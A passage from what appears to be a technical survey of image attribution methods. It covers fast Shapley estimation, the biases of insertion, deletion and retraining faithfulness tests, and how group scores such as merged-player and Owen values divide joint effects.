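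MMBS also draws a random order but reveals the values in a few large steps. With eight steps, each reveals 18,816 colour values scattered over the image. To divide the change within a step, the method picks a random point between the images before and after the step and calculates the gradient there. Each revealed value's score is its gradient multiplied by the amount it changed. One gradient calculation scores all the values in the step, so a pass takes 8 gradient calculations instead of 150,529 runs.

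MMBS estimates Integrated Gradients when it uses one step, and the Shapley values when it uses one step per colour value. Eight steps can already come close to the Shapley values because two given colour values fall in the same step only about one time in eight.

| | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values per image | 150,528 | 442,368 |
| One pass of permutation sampling | 696 seconds | 6,064 seconds |
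| One pass of MMBS with 8 steps | 0.23 seconds | 0.28 seconds |
| 1,024 passes of MMBS with 8 steps | about 4 minutes | about 5 minutes |

The last row matters because Schut and colleagues used 1,024 passes per image in their main comparison. At the measured speed, that many permutation passes would take about eight days per image on the ResNet.

The accuracy of MMBS was checked on Fashion MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel pictures of clothes, using 10,000 passes of permutation sampling as the reference. The relative squared error was close to zero with eight or more steps and 10,000 passes, but with one step it stayed above 1.1, which is worse than a map of zeros. On ImageNet, computing the same reference would have taken too long. The longest permutation sampling run there had 100 passes, so the evidence that MMBS is close to the Shapley values on ImageNet is weaker.

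Schut and colleagues also used the deletion test, which hides pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's score falls. A lower result means a faster fall, which is better. On the ResNet, the result was 0.014 for MMBS and 0.029 for the best of the other methods. On the vision transformer, the results were much closer, at 0.023 and 0.024 respectively. The other methods all use gradients, so the test doesn't show how MMBS compares with RISE or KernelSHAP.

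XRAI, a method that ranks superpixels, scored 0.158 at best on the ResNet, about the same as a random order of pixels at 0.160. The random order's result shows that hiding scattered pixels quickly lowers the score even when the order contains no information. The test therefore favors fine maps over compact regions, so XRAI's poor result is only weak evidence against scoring groups.

The result also depends on the replacement value. MMBS with a black baseline scored 0.011 when the test also painted pixels black. When the test painted them white, the same maps scored 0.183, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline did better at 0.080. MMBS also needs the network's gradients, so it can't explain a model that returns only its outputs.

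MMBS weakens the argument that Shapley values for single pixels take too much computation, but not the argument from joint effects, which would hold even if every estimate were exact.

### What a fixed number of runs can buy

A user who can only run the model still controls the error mainly through the number of regions. The widely used SHAP library's guide *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer* recommends 300 to 500 runs per image for a method that saves runs by splitting the image into a tree of regions. With 500 runs, permutation sampling could make only two complete passes over 196 patches.

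The table shows how quickly the error grows in a simple case. Suppose an object covers a quarter of a 224 by 224 pixel image, and the model returns 1 if the whole object is visible and 0 otherwise. The user can run the model 2,000 times. The error is the standard deviation of the estimate for a region of the object, as a percentage of that region's true value.

| Grid | Width of a region | Complete passes | True value of an object region | Typical error |
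|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 56 pixels | 133 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 8 by 8 | 28 pixels | 31 | 0.0625 | 70% |
| 14 by 14 | 16 pixels | 10 | 0.020 | 219% |
| 28 by 28 | 8 pixels | 2 | 0.005 | 987% |

In each pass, the patch that happens to complete the object gets the whole output. On the 14 by 14 grid, the object has 49 patches, so after ten passes at least 39 of them still score zero. The map would show a few bright patches scattered over the object, and a user might wrongly conclude that the model relies on those details.

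The all-or-nothing model is an extreme case. If every region contributed separately, one pass would be exact on any grid. KernelSHAP and its successors would also have smaller errors than permutation sampling in the all-or-nothing case, partly because hiding single patches quickly shows which ones the output depends on. But finer grids also need more runs under Musco and Witter's bound. If γ stays the same, going from 16 regions to 196 takes at least 12 times as many runs for the same guarantee.

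Permutation sampling would take about 415,000 runs to reduce the error on the 14 by 14 grid to 15%. The 4 by 4 grid needs only 2,000, but its regions are so large that a dog's ear and the grass beside it could easily share one score.

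## How the faithfulness of an attribution is tested

Faithfulness is the agreement between an attribution and the model's behaviour when someone hides or reveals regions. Even an exact Shapley value can have low faithfulness when particular regions are hidden. Plausibility is agreement with what a person would point to, usually the outline of the object. Sarpong and Commey note that a method can do well on either faithfulness or plausibility and fail the other.

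### Object outlines measure plausibility

Many papers compare an attribution map with a box or outline a person has drawn around the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the box. Other tests measure how much the map's top-ranked area overlaps the outline. None of these tests runs the model on a masked image, so they can't show whether the model uses the area the map highlights.

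Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A map that correctly marks the road gets a lower overlap score for doing so. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the same point about any classifier that uses an object's surroundings. The opposite mistake is worse for a user looking for shortcuts. If a wolf classifier relies on snow, a map that marks exactly the wolf gets a perfect overlap score but doesn't show the reliance on snow.

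Overlap with the object is evidence of faithfulness only if we already know that the model uses the object and nothing else. RISE scored a hit in 87% of cases for the VGG16 network on a standard set of photographs, but Petsiuk and colleagues warn that such accuracy may not reflect what causes the network's output. Their insertion and deletion tests need no human annotation.

### The insertion and deletion tests

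The insertion and deletion tests use only the order in which an attribution ranks the regions. The insertion test starts with a fully masked image and reveals the regions from most to least important. The deletion test starts with the complete image and hides the regions in the same order. After each step, the tester records the model's score for the class. The result of each test is the area under the curve of these scores, plotted against the share of regions revealed or hidden. A faithful attribution should have a large insertion area and a small deletion area.

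Let Sₖ be the set of the first k regions in the order, and Rₖ the set of all the others. With n regions, the trapezoid rule gives

insertion = (1/n) × Σ [v(Sₖ₋₁) + v(Sₖ)] / 2

deletion = (1/n) × Σ [v(Rₖ₋₁) + v(Rₖ)] / 2

where both sums run from k = 1 to n. Petsiuk and colleagues fill hidden regions with blur for insertion and with a constant colour for deletion. On a constant background, an oval patch of revealed pixels might look like a balloon to the network, and blur avoids such sharp outlines. But blur is a poor way to delete a small area, because a good classifier can guess the missing detail from the surroundings. The two areas usually come from two different tables of masked scores.

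The tests can disagree even when they use the same table. Here are two possible orders for the dog example, where A and B are the halves of the face, C is the ball and D is the background.

| Regions revealed or hidden | Insertion, order A, B, C, D | Insertion, order A, C, B, D | Deletion, order A, B, C, D | Deletion, order A, C, B, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
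| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area | 0.525 | 0.400 | 0.175 | 0.150 |

The order A, B, C, D scores better on insertion, and A, C, B, D scores better on deletion. This is because a joint effect appears only when its whole set is visible, but disappears as soon as one member is hidden. On insertion, an order therefore scores better if it completes the face before moving on. On deletion, hiding A already removes everything the face contributes, so hiding the other half next changes nothing, while hiding the ball next removes the last 0.1.

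The difference can be much larger. Suppose an object covers 49 of 196 patches, and a model returns 1 only if the whole object is visible. One attribution ranks all 49 object patches first. Another ranks one object patch first, then the entire background, then the other 48 object patches. Both have a deletion area of 0.003, but their insertion areas are 0.75 and 0.003. If the model instead returns 1 whenever any object patch is visible, both attributions have an insertion area of almost 1, and only their deletion areas differ. Neither test alone detects both kinds of joint effect, which is a good reason to run both.

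The size of the scores also doesn't affect the test results, because only the order counts. Occlusion, RISE, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value give different scores, but they all rank A and B first, C next and D last, so they all get the same areas.

### Known biases

An insertion or deletion area is hard to interpret without the area for a random order as a comparison. In the dog example, a random order scores 0.281 on average in both tests. For a network that recognises signs in Bangla sign language, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports an insertion area of 0.605 for a random order of pixels and 0.888 for Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients. Without the random-order result, an insertion area of 0.6 might look good. The deletion areas were 0.211 for the random order and 0.081 for Grad-CAM.

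A more serious problem is that the tests hide regions in the same way as the methods they evaluate, so both can share the same error. Suppose a network has missingness bias and classifies images with black patches as crossword puzzles. An occlusion map made with black fill will give high scores to the regions where a black patch most disrupts the prediction, and a deletion test with black fill will then confirm that ranking. Changing the fill can change which method scores best, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a comparison in which the ranking of six methods depended on it. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the result also depends on the size of the regions and on whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

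The deletion test also favors attributions that concentrate on a few regions, while insertion favors those that spread out. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) introduced HSIC, a method that measures how strongly the output depends statistically on whether each patch is visible. On ResNet-50, HSIC beat RISE on deletion (0.105 against 0.114) but lost on insertion (0.481 against 0.554). They suggest that RISE's maps are more spread out, so the early insertion steps reveal more useful secondary information.

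Novello and colleagues found the same trade-off within their own method when they changed the patch size. The table shows averages over 27 runs on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Grid | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 0.402 | 0.097 |
| 9 by 9 | 0.354 | 0.092 |
| 10 by 10 | 0.340 | 0.090 |

A researcher could therefore improve either score by choosing a different grid. This affects any comparison between single regions and groups, because the two differ in size by definition. A fair test would hide and reveal the same units for every method, and include a random order of those units for comparison.

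Novello and colleagues prefer deletion because most of its area comes from the first few steps, when the image still resembles the original. This is an advantage, but it also means deletion can't distinguish an attribution that finds one patch of the object from one that finds all 49.

Some tests use the scores themselves, not just their order. One of these, μFidelity, hides random sets of 20% of the regions and measures the correlation between the sum of each set's scores and the fall in the output. It directly tests whether scores for single regions predict the effect of hiding a group. Novello and colleagues compared 12 methods and variants on ResNet-50. None had a correlation above 0.23, and KernelSHAP's was 0.10. The low values are partly due to the test, since large random sets tend to have similar totals, which leaves little variation to predict.

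### Retraining on masked images

If the score falls when important pixels are removed, the cause may be the loss of information or just the unfamiliar look of the image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated the two causes in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a test called ROAR (Remove and Retrain). They computed an attribution for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the modified images. A larger drop in the new network's accuracy indicates a better attribution.

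Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The original ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 0.5% on these images, while one retrained on such images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on complete images. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the model. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third gradient method all did worse than a random ordering of the pixels under ROAR, although they had appeared to work without retraining. The study did not include occlusion or Shapley values.

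However, as with Jain and colleagues' retrained ResNet, ROAR tests a different network from the one the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a fall in accuracy very likely means that the original network used the removed pixels. Stable accuracy is weaker evidence that it ignored them. Suppose an attribution correctly shows that a classifier recognises wolves by snow. Once the snow is removed, the new network can learn to recognise the wolves themselves, so its accuracy stays high and the correct attribution scores badly. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the images, which may not reflect what the original network used. Formby and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training the explained model with masks from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the same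 idea to text.

ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, which required training 120 networks. That was too many for ImageNet, so the experiment used the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

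Another flaw is that the shape of the hidden area can reveal the label. If an attribution marks exactly the dog, the new network can learn to recognise the dog-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values, and found that the masks carried information about the class. It proposes a test called ROAD (Remove and Debias), which fills each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, making the mask hard to detect. ROAD also skips the retraining, so it takes far less computation than ROAR.

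*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both tests favour blurry maps. An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) is consistent with this. Two methods with smooth maps did slightly better under ROAR than one with a more detailed map, and blurring the detailed map closed the gap. A likely reason is that a model can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a large missing block. The deletion test with a constant fill has the opposite bias, as the results for MMBS and XRAI suggested. An attribution over groups could therefore beat an equally faithful attribution on one test and lose to it on another.

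### Networks with known answers

We could judge a test of faithfulness directly if we knew which pixels a network uses. One approach is to train a network on artificial images in which only certain shapes determine the label, but the network may not use all of those shapes. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on such images, and it reached 100% accuracy by relying on the shapes near the edge of the image. It never used those in the centre.

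Zhang and colleagues instead set the weights of a network by hand. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, and it reports which colour covers the most pixels in an image of coloured patches. Every patch pixel matters equally. Pixels of the chosen colour count for the class, and those of the other patch colours count against it.

Zhang and colleagues compared attributions with this known answer, using a measure that is high if an attribution covers all the relevant pixels and little else. Occlusion passed when its fill matched the background exactly but failed with plain black, even though the background was a nearly black grey. LIME passed with superpixels from a modern segmentation model but failed with those from an older algorithm. Whether a method is faithful to a given network can thus depend on the fill and the regions.

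They also ranked the attribution methods by how well they matched the known answer, and checked whether three common tests produced the same ranking. The third test, Sensitivity-N, is similar to μFidelity. They did this for a plain version of the network, which ignores unfamiliar colours, and for a version that responds to them unpredictably, to imitate how a trained network reacts to masked images.

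| Test | Rank correlation with the known answer, plain network | Rank correlation, network that reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The insertion test was almost useless for ranking the methods when unfamiliar colours were involved. Even on the plain network, neither insertion nor deletion came close to a perfect correlation of 1. Zhang and colleagues concede that a hand-built network does not fully resemble a trained one. Their network also counts pixels one by one, so its logits contain no joint effects, and the experiment can't show how well the tests handle joint evidence like the dog's face.

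### When the test becomes the training target

If a large insertion area and a small deletion area define a good attribution, a program can search for the order with the best areas. Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), published in 2025, does this separately for each image. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, April 2026) presents AHA, a separate network that learns to produce such orders for any image. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, October 2026) presents a similar network called Ra-NEM.

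To train Ra-NEM, Møller and colleagues pick a random number k, show the classifier only the k pixels that Ra-NEM ranks highest, and fill the rest with black, blur or noise. They then adjust Ra-NEM to raise the probability of the class the classifier predicted for the complete image. The insertion area is this probability averaged over all values of k. Selecting the top k pixels has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth approximation during training.

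The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 |
| Average | 0.494 | 0.422 | 0.374 |

Ra-NEM had the highest average of the nine methods in the study and came first on every network except VGG16, where it came fifth. Training took 12 to 16 minutes per network, after which Ra-NEM needed 0.004 seconds per image, compared with about 13 seconds for RISE. RISE tests each image afresh, whereas Ra-NEM uses a trained network to predict a good order, and that prediction may be poor, as the VGG16 result suggests.

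Møller and colleagues derive that optimising the insertion area also optimises the deletion area. But they formally define deletion as removing the least important pixels first, which makes its curve a mirror image of the insertion curve. The dog example is a counterexample for the usual deletion test, which removes the most important pixels first, because the best order for insertion differs from the best order for deletion.

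Once a method is trained to improve the area, the area is no longer independent evidence of its faithfulness, though a better area is still a better answer for someone who wants to know which pixels raise the output fastest under a given fill. We should expect a method trained for a test to beat methods that weren't, so the informative results come from other tests. Møller and colleagues' results with different fills are mildly reassuring. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM led RISE with all three fills, though its lead shrank from 0.199 with black to 0.063 with blur, and Ra-NEM had also been trained with all three.

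As a harder check, Schinagl and colleagues compare AHA and MDA with TIS, a method that leaves out tokens of a vision transformer and isn't trained on either test. Higher values are better in all three columns.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion, MDA's choice of fills | Insertion minus deletion, average of three fills | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.496 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.456 | 0.498 |
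| AHA | 0.716 | 0.473 | 0.555 |

MDA beats TIS with the fills from its own paper but loses to it in the other two columns. AHA's large lead over TIS also nearly disappears under ROAD. The columns use different scales, and the middle one covers 50,000 photographs instead of 5,000, so the sizes of the gaps aren't strictly comparable. The changes in ranking are still good evidence that much of the gain from optimising a test is specific to that version of the test. However, three further optimisation steps on each image raise AHA to 0.527 in the middle column, ahead of TIS.

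Schinagl and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warn that a network trained to rank single pixels could learn to exploit fine patterns that disrupt the classifier. To guard against this, they group pixels into squares of random size and position, 8 to 32 pixels wide, when training AHA. They also cite AHA's overlap with object outlines as confirmation that its maps aren't an artefact of the training, but overlap measures only plausibility.

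Another of their experiments shows why this distinction matters. They retrained a classifier on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, so that it learned to rely on the circle. AHA, which they had trained on the original classifier, still highlighted the usual features of the class, and it highlighted the circle only after several optimisation steps with the new classifier. A planted shortcut is a stronger test than a large area because the experimenter has good reason to know what the attribution should find.

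Even the best order of single regions can't always reveal the best set of every size. Møller and colleagues prove that it does if each of these sets contains the smaller ones, but they admit that this condition is unrealistic for many models. The condition fails in the dog example, where the best single region is the ball, with a score of 0.1, and the best pair is the two halves of the face, with a score of 0.6. Revealing the best set at each size would give an insertion area of 0.55, but no order of single regions can exceed 0.525, because an order that starts with the ball can't show the whole face at the second step.

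## What the importance of a group means

In the dog example, half of the face adds nothing on its own and the whole face adds 0.6, so it makes sense to give the face a single score. There are several ways to calculate that score, and they give different results. The table shows four of them for the group {A, B}, the two halves of the face.

| Score | How to calculate it | Value for {A, B} |
|---|---|---|
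| Sum of Shapley values | Score each region separately, then add | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Group occlusion score | Hide the whole group and show everything else | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Merged-player value | Treat the group as one region and take its Shapley value | 0.75 |
| Sum of Owen values | Score each region, but reveal each group's regions one after another | 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75 |

All four are exact and use the same table of masked scores, so the differences come entirely from the definitions.

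The simplest option is to add up the members' Shapley values. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) does this with approximate Shapley values for models that predict Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer stage from gene activity. There are too many genes to read one by one, so the paper adds up the scores within known sets of related genes. Some genes belong to several sets, so it rescales the totals to correct for the overlap. Without such a correction, the overlapping groups {A, B} and {B, C} would get 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4, although the model's output is only 1.0. If the groups form a partition, the sums add up correctly, and a user can redraw the groups without running the model again.

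The group occlusion score takes one extra run of the model and detects redundant evidence that single-region occlusion misses, such as the two interchangeable dogs. It still double-counts an effect that regions inside the group produce jointly with regions outside it. For example, the scores for the face (0.9) and the ball (0.4) add up to 1.3 because both include the 0.3 that the face and the ball produce together.

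The merged-player value avoids this double counting. The players are now the face, the ball and the background, which never changes the score. If the face appears before the ball, it raises the score from 0 to 0.6. If it appears after the ball, it raises the score from 0.1 to 1.0, a gain of 0.9. The face's value is the average of 0.6 and 0.9, which is 0.75. The ball's value is the average of 0.1 and 0.4, which is 0.25, so the values add up to 1.0.

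In *The Shapley Group Value*, Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014) propose this value for choosing the best group of a given size, such as the members of a terrorist network whose removal would weaken it most. They point out that the players with the highest individual values do not generally form the most valuable group. They merge one group at a time and leave the other players separate, whereas Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, merge every group of a partition at once. Both versions give {A, B} the same value if the ball and the background remain single regions.

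Adding an irrelevant region to a group doesn't change its merged-player value, so {A, B, D} also gets 0.75. A high score for a large superpixel therefore means some part of it matters, though other parts may not. Naudot and colleagues add that a group can score highly because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter separately. For example, two regions that each add 0.375 on their own would also get 0.75 together.

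### Why merging changes the total

The sum of the members' Shapley values is 0.8 and the merged-player value is 0.75. To see where the difference comes from, take a joint effect of a set with a regions inside the group and b regions outside it. If all the regions are separate players, they share the effect equally, so the group's members together receive a/(a + b) of it. After merging, the group is just one of 1 + b players and receives 1/(1 + b). The sum exceeds the merged-player value by

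a/(a + b) − 1/(1 + b) = b(a − 1) / [(a + b)(1 + b)]

times the size of the effect. The 0.6 for the face lies entirely inside the group, so b is 0 and both scores include all of it. The 0.3 for the face with the ball has a = 2 and b = 1. The members receive two thirds of it separately, or 0.2, but only half of it when merged, or 0.15. This accounts for the whole difference of 0.05.

The same formula holds for OR effects, which the Shapley value also divides equally. With three interchangeable dogs, a group of two scores 2/3 if we add the dogs' individual Shapley values and 1/2 if we merge the two into a single player. The group's occlusion score is 0, because the third dog is still visible when the other two are hidden.

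The two totals agree on an effect if the group contains only one of the effect's regions (a = 1) or all of them (b = 0). Otherwise, merging can change the scores a lot. Suppose a user merges 48 of the object's 49 patches, all of which must be visible for an output of 1. Their separate Shapley values add up to 48/49, or about 98% of the output, but the merged group gets only half, and the remaining patch gets the other half.

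Game theorists know this from voting. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) shows that if a decision needs the votes of all n players and k of them merge, the merged player gets 1/(n − k + 1) of the power, less than the k/n they would have separately. Equal shares make sense when each party has a veto, whatever its size. They are harder to accept in a heatmap, where a user might conclude that the patch left out of the group is as informative as the rest of the object.

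Merging each group of a partition into a single unit changes the formula slightly. A joint effect among regions from g groups is split equally between those groups, so each gets 1/g of the effect, however many of the regions it contains. This share equals the sum of its regions' Shapley shares of the effect if the effect involves the same number of regions in each of the g groups.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the two totals agree if the model is a sum of functions that each use the features of only one group, and the groups are statistically independent. The second condition is needed because they use conditional removal, in which the groups that remain affect what replaces the removed ones. With a fixed fill, the first condition is enough. They see no reason to prefer the sum, because it takes longer to compute and the results are generally not proper Shapley values for the groups.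 They overlook an advantage of the sum, which leaves the ball's score at 0.2 when the face is merged instead of raising it to 0.25. Naudot and colleagues warn that merged scores from different partitions are not directly comparable, because each partition defines a different game.

A small gap between the two totals doesn't show that a group is well chosen. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) suggests that the gap can measure higher-order effects between features of different groups, since pairwise effects cancel. But this cancellation also hides bad groups. For example, the group {A, D} combines half of the face with the background. Both totals are 0.4, even though the group separates the two halves of the face, which have a joint effect of 0.6.

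*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) gives an example in which neither summing the Shapley values of a group's members nor merging the group into one player distinguishes two groups that have different effects when hidden. In image terms, suppose there are two dog faces, and each adds 1 to a logit if both of its halves are visible. One group consists of both halves of one face, and the other consists of one half of each face. Both groups score 1 by either method. But hiding the first group lowers the logit by 1, while hiding the second lowers it by 2 because both faces are then incomplete.

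Their alternative, the Union Shapley value, removes the members one at a time and adds up the Shapley value each has just before its removal. The order of removal makes no difference. The two halves of one face get 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, because the second half contributes nothing once the first is gone. The halves of different faces get 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. This separates the two groups, but the values no longer divide up the output. In the original dog example, the face gets 0.4, the ball 0.2 and the background 0, for a total of only 0.6. A user who only needs to know which group does more damage when hidden can already tell from the group occlusion scores of 1 and 2.

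### The Owen value

The user can't tell from a merged-player value how the parts of a group contribute. The Owen value gives each region its own score while taking the groups into account. Owen introduced it in 1977 for games whose players belong to unions, such as negotiations in which some players prefer to act together.

The calculation reveals the regions one group at a time, with the groups in random order and the regions in random order within each group. As with the Shapley value, each region's value is the change in the score when it appears, averaged over such orders.

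For the partition {A, B}, {C}, {D}, this rules out orders that put the ball between the two halves of the face. The background never changes the score, so we can ignore D, which leaves four orders of A, B and C.

| Order | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

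The general formula combines two sets of Shapley weights, one for the groups and one for the regions within a group. Let region i belong to a group G with g regions, and let there be m groups in total. Then

Owen(i) = Σ Σ [|R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m!] × [|S|! (g − |S| − 1)! / g!] × [v(Q and S, with i) − v(Q and S)]

The outer sum runs over all collections R of the other groups, and Q contains every region in the groups in R. The inner sum runs over all sets S of regions in G that don't include i. In every mask, each other group is either completely visible or completely hidden, and only region i's own group can be partly visible.

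The members' Owen values always add up to the merged-player value. In any permitted order, the members of G appear one after another, so their changes add up to the difference between the score just before the group appears and the score just after. The merged player would receive the same amount in the same order of groups. Averaging over all permitted orders therefore gives the merged-player value, which is 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75 for the face.

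He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, also give a formula in terms of joint effects:

Owen(i) = Σ I(T) / (number of groups that T touches × number of T's regions in i's group)

The sum runs over all sets T that contain i. The Owen value divides the joint effect of each T equally among the groups that have regions in T, then divides each group's share equally among those regions. For A, this gives 0.6/(1 × 2) + 0.3/(2 × 2) = 0.375. If every region forms its own group, or if one group contains the whole image, the Owen value equals the ordinary Shapley value.

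### When the partition cuts through an object

Suppose a segmentation algorithm mistakenly groups half of the face with the ball, giving the partition {A}, {B, C}, {D}. The joint effects of {A, B} and of {A, B, C} now each span two groups.

- A gets 0.6/2 + 0.3/2 = 0.45
- B gets 0.6/2 + 0.3/4 = 0.375
- C gets 0.1 + 0.3/4 = 0.175

The values still add up to 1.0. But A's value is 20% higher than B's, although swapping the two halves would leave every masked score unchanged. A user might conclude that the network relies more on one side of the face, when the difference comes only from the partition.

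The problem can be much worse with uneven groups. In the example of the object with 49 patches, the patch left out gets an Owen value of 1/2. The other 48 split the remaining half equally, getting 1/96 each, so one patch scores 48 times as much as another with the same role.

These results follow from the axioms behind the Owen value. Owen's five axioms, as He and colleagues recount them, are efficiency, additivity, the null-player axiom (another name for the dummy axiom), symmetry within unions and symmetry between unions. The last one requires equal totals for two groups that make the same difference when each is treated as a single player, whatever their sizes. No symmetry axiom covers two regions in different groups.

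He and colleagues replace symmetry between unions with a weaker requirement and another axiom, and prove that the Owen value is still the only solution. The weaker requirement applies only if every player in one group is useless without every player in the other. The single patch and the group of 48 meet this strict condition, so they must still get equal totals. To avoid this result, a user has to draw better groups or use a different value.

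### Testing whether regions belong together

Zheng and colleagues try to explain why group scores differ from the scores of their members, and to use the explanation to recognise good groups. They define a "conflict" as a difference between a group's attribution under one partition and the sum of its members' attributions under another. For the merged-player value, {A, B} has a conflict because these two quantities are 0.75 and 0.8.

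But their theorem uses a different score for the group G:

coalition score(G) = Σ (|G| / |T|) × I(T)

The sum runs over all sets T that contain every region of G, and I(T) includes both AND and OR effects. The theorem splits the sum of the members' Shapley values into two parts. The shared part is the coalition score. The conflicting part comes from joint effects that involve some of the group's regions but not all of them:

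conflicting part = Σ (regions of T in G / |T|) × I(T)

The table applies the theorem to five groups in the dog example, leaving the other regions separate for the merged-player value.

| Group | Sum of Shapley values | Coalition score | Conflicting part | Merged-player value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.75 |
| {B, C} | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| {A, D} | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
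| {A, B, C} | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| {A, B, D} | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The split is correct, but it doesn't explain the conflict that Zheng and colleagues define. According to the theorem, {A, B} has no conflict, yet merging it changes the total, while {A, D} has a conflicting part of 0.4, yet merging it leaves the total the same. For pairs of regions, the theorem attributes the conflict to the wrong effects. An effect that involves only one region of a pair has a = 1, which never creates a gap between the sum and the merged-player value. The gap comes only from effects that involve both regions and something outside the pair, which the theorem counts as shared.

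The coalition score is also a poor measure of how much a group contributes. It counts only effects that involve the whole group, so adding the background to the face lowers the score from 0.8 to 0. Zheng and colleagues accept this and state it as their version of the dummy axiom. All four regions together also get 0, although they produce the entire output. Few regions of a real image are completely irrelevant, but a large superpixel could still get a tiny score because few strong effects need every part of it.

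Kępczyński and Skibski help to explain this behaviour by distinguishing group values that measure total worth from those that measure synergy. If every region contributes separately, a measure of worth gives a group the sum of its members' contributions, while a measure of synergy gives zero to any group of two or more. By this test, the merged-player value and the sum of Shapley values both measure worth, and the coalition score measures synergy.

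Synergy is still useful for deciding which regions to group. Zheng and colleagues propose three measures, each close to 1 for a good group and close to 0 for a bad one.

- R(i) splits a member's Shapley value into the part from effects that involve the whole group and the part from all other effects. It divides the size of the first part by the sizes of both parts added together.
- R′(i) makes the same comparison but ignores the sign of every effect before adding, so positive and negative effects can't cancel.
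- Q(G) extends R′ to the whole group, giving the share of its members' total effect strength that comes from effects involving all of them.

For {A, B}, all three are 1. For {B, C}, R is 0.25 for B and 0.5 for C, and Q is 0.33, so {B, C} correctly scores as a worse group. But Q is only 0.3 for {A, B, C}, even though that group contains everything the model uses. The measures give higher scores to regions that always act as a unit, and can give a low score to a larger group that is reasonable to report as a whole.

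The coalition score and Q also depend on how the method describes the model. The OR effect of the two interchangeable dogs gives the pair a coalition score of 1 and a Q of 1. If we describe the same masked scores using only AND effects, with 1 for each dog and −1 for the pair, the coalition score becomes −1 and Q falls to 1/3. Zheng and colleagues choose the description with the smallest total effect strength, which here is the OR effect. For a real network, this choice adds another fitting step, whose result could change the conclusion about a group.

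Zheng and colleagues first tested the measures on networks trained to reproduce 20 functions with known joint effects. Average Q was 0.948 for groups that always acted as a unit, 0.590 for groups that sometimes did, and 0.013 for groups that never did. This is good evidence that the measures work when the joint effects are clear. The contrast was smaller in a test of a BERT language model on film reviews, where Q was 0.743 for the phrase "mesmerizing performances" and 0.425 for "rivaling blair", which includes only the first word of the film title "Blair Witch".

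The image experiments used two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, trained on handwritten digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Each image was divided into 8 by 8 regions, and ten were picked by hand. Some were neighbours that formed a recognisable part, and others were random. A group of three regions covering a horse's head had high values on all three measures, while randomly chosen groups had low values.

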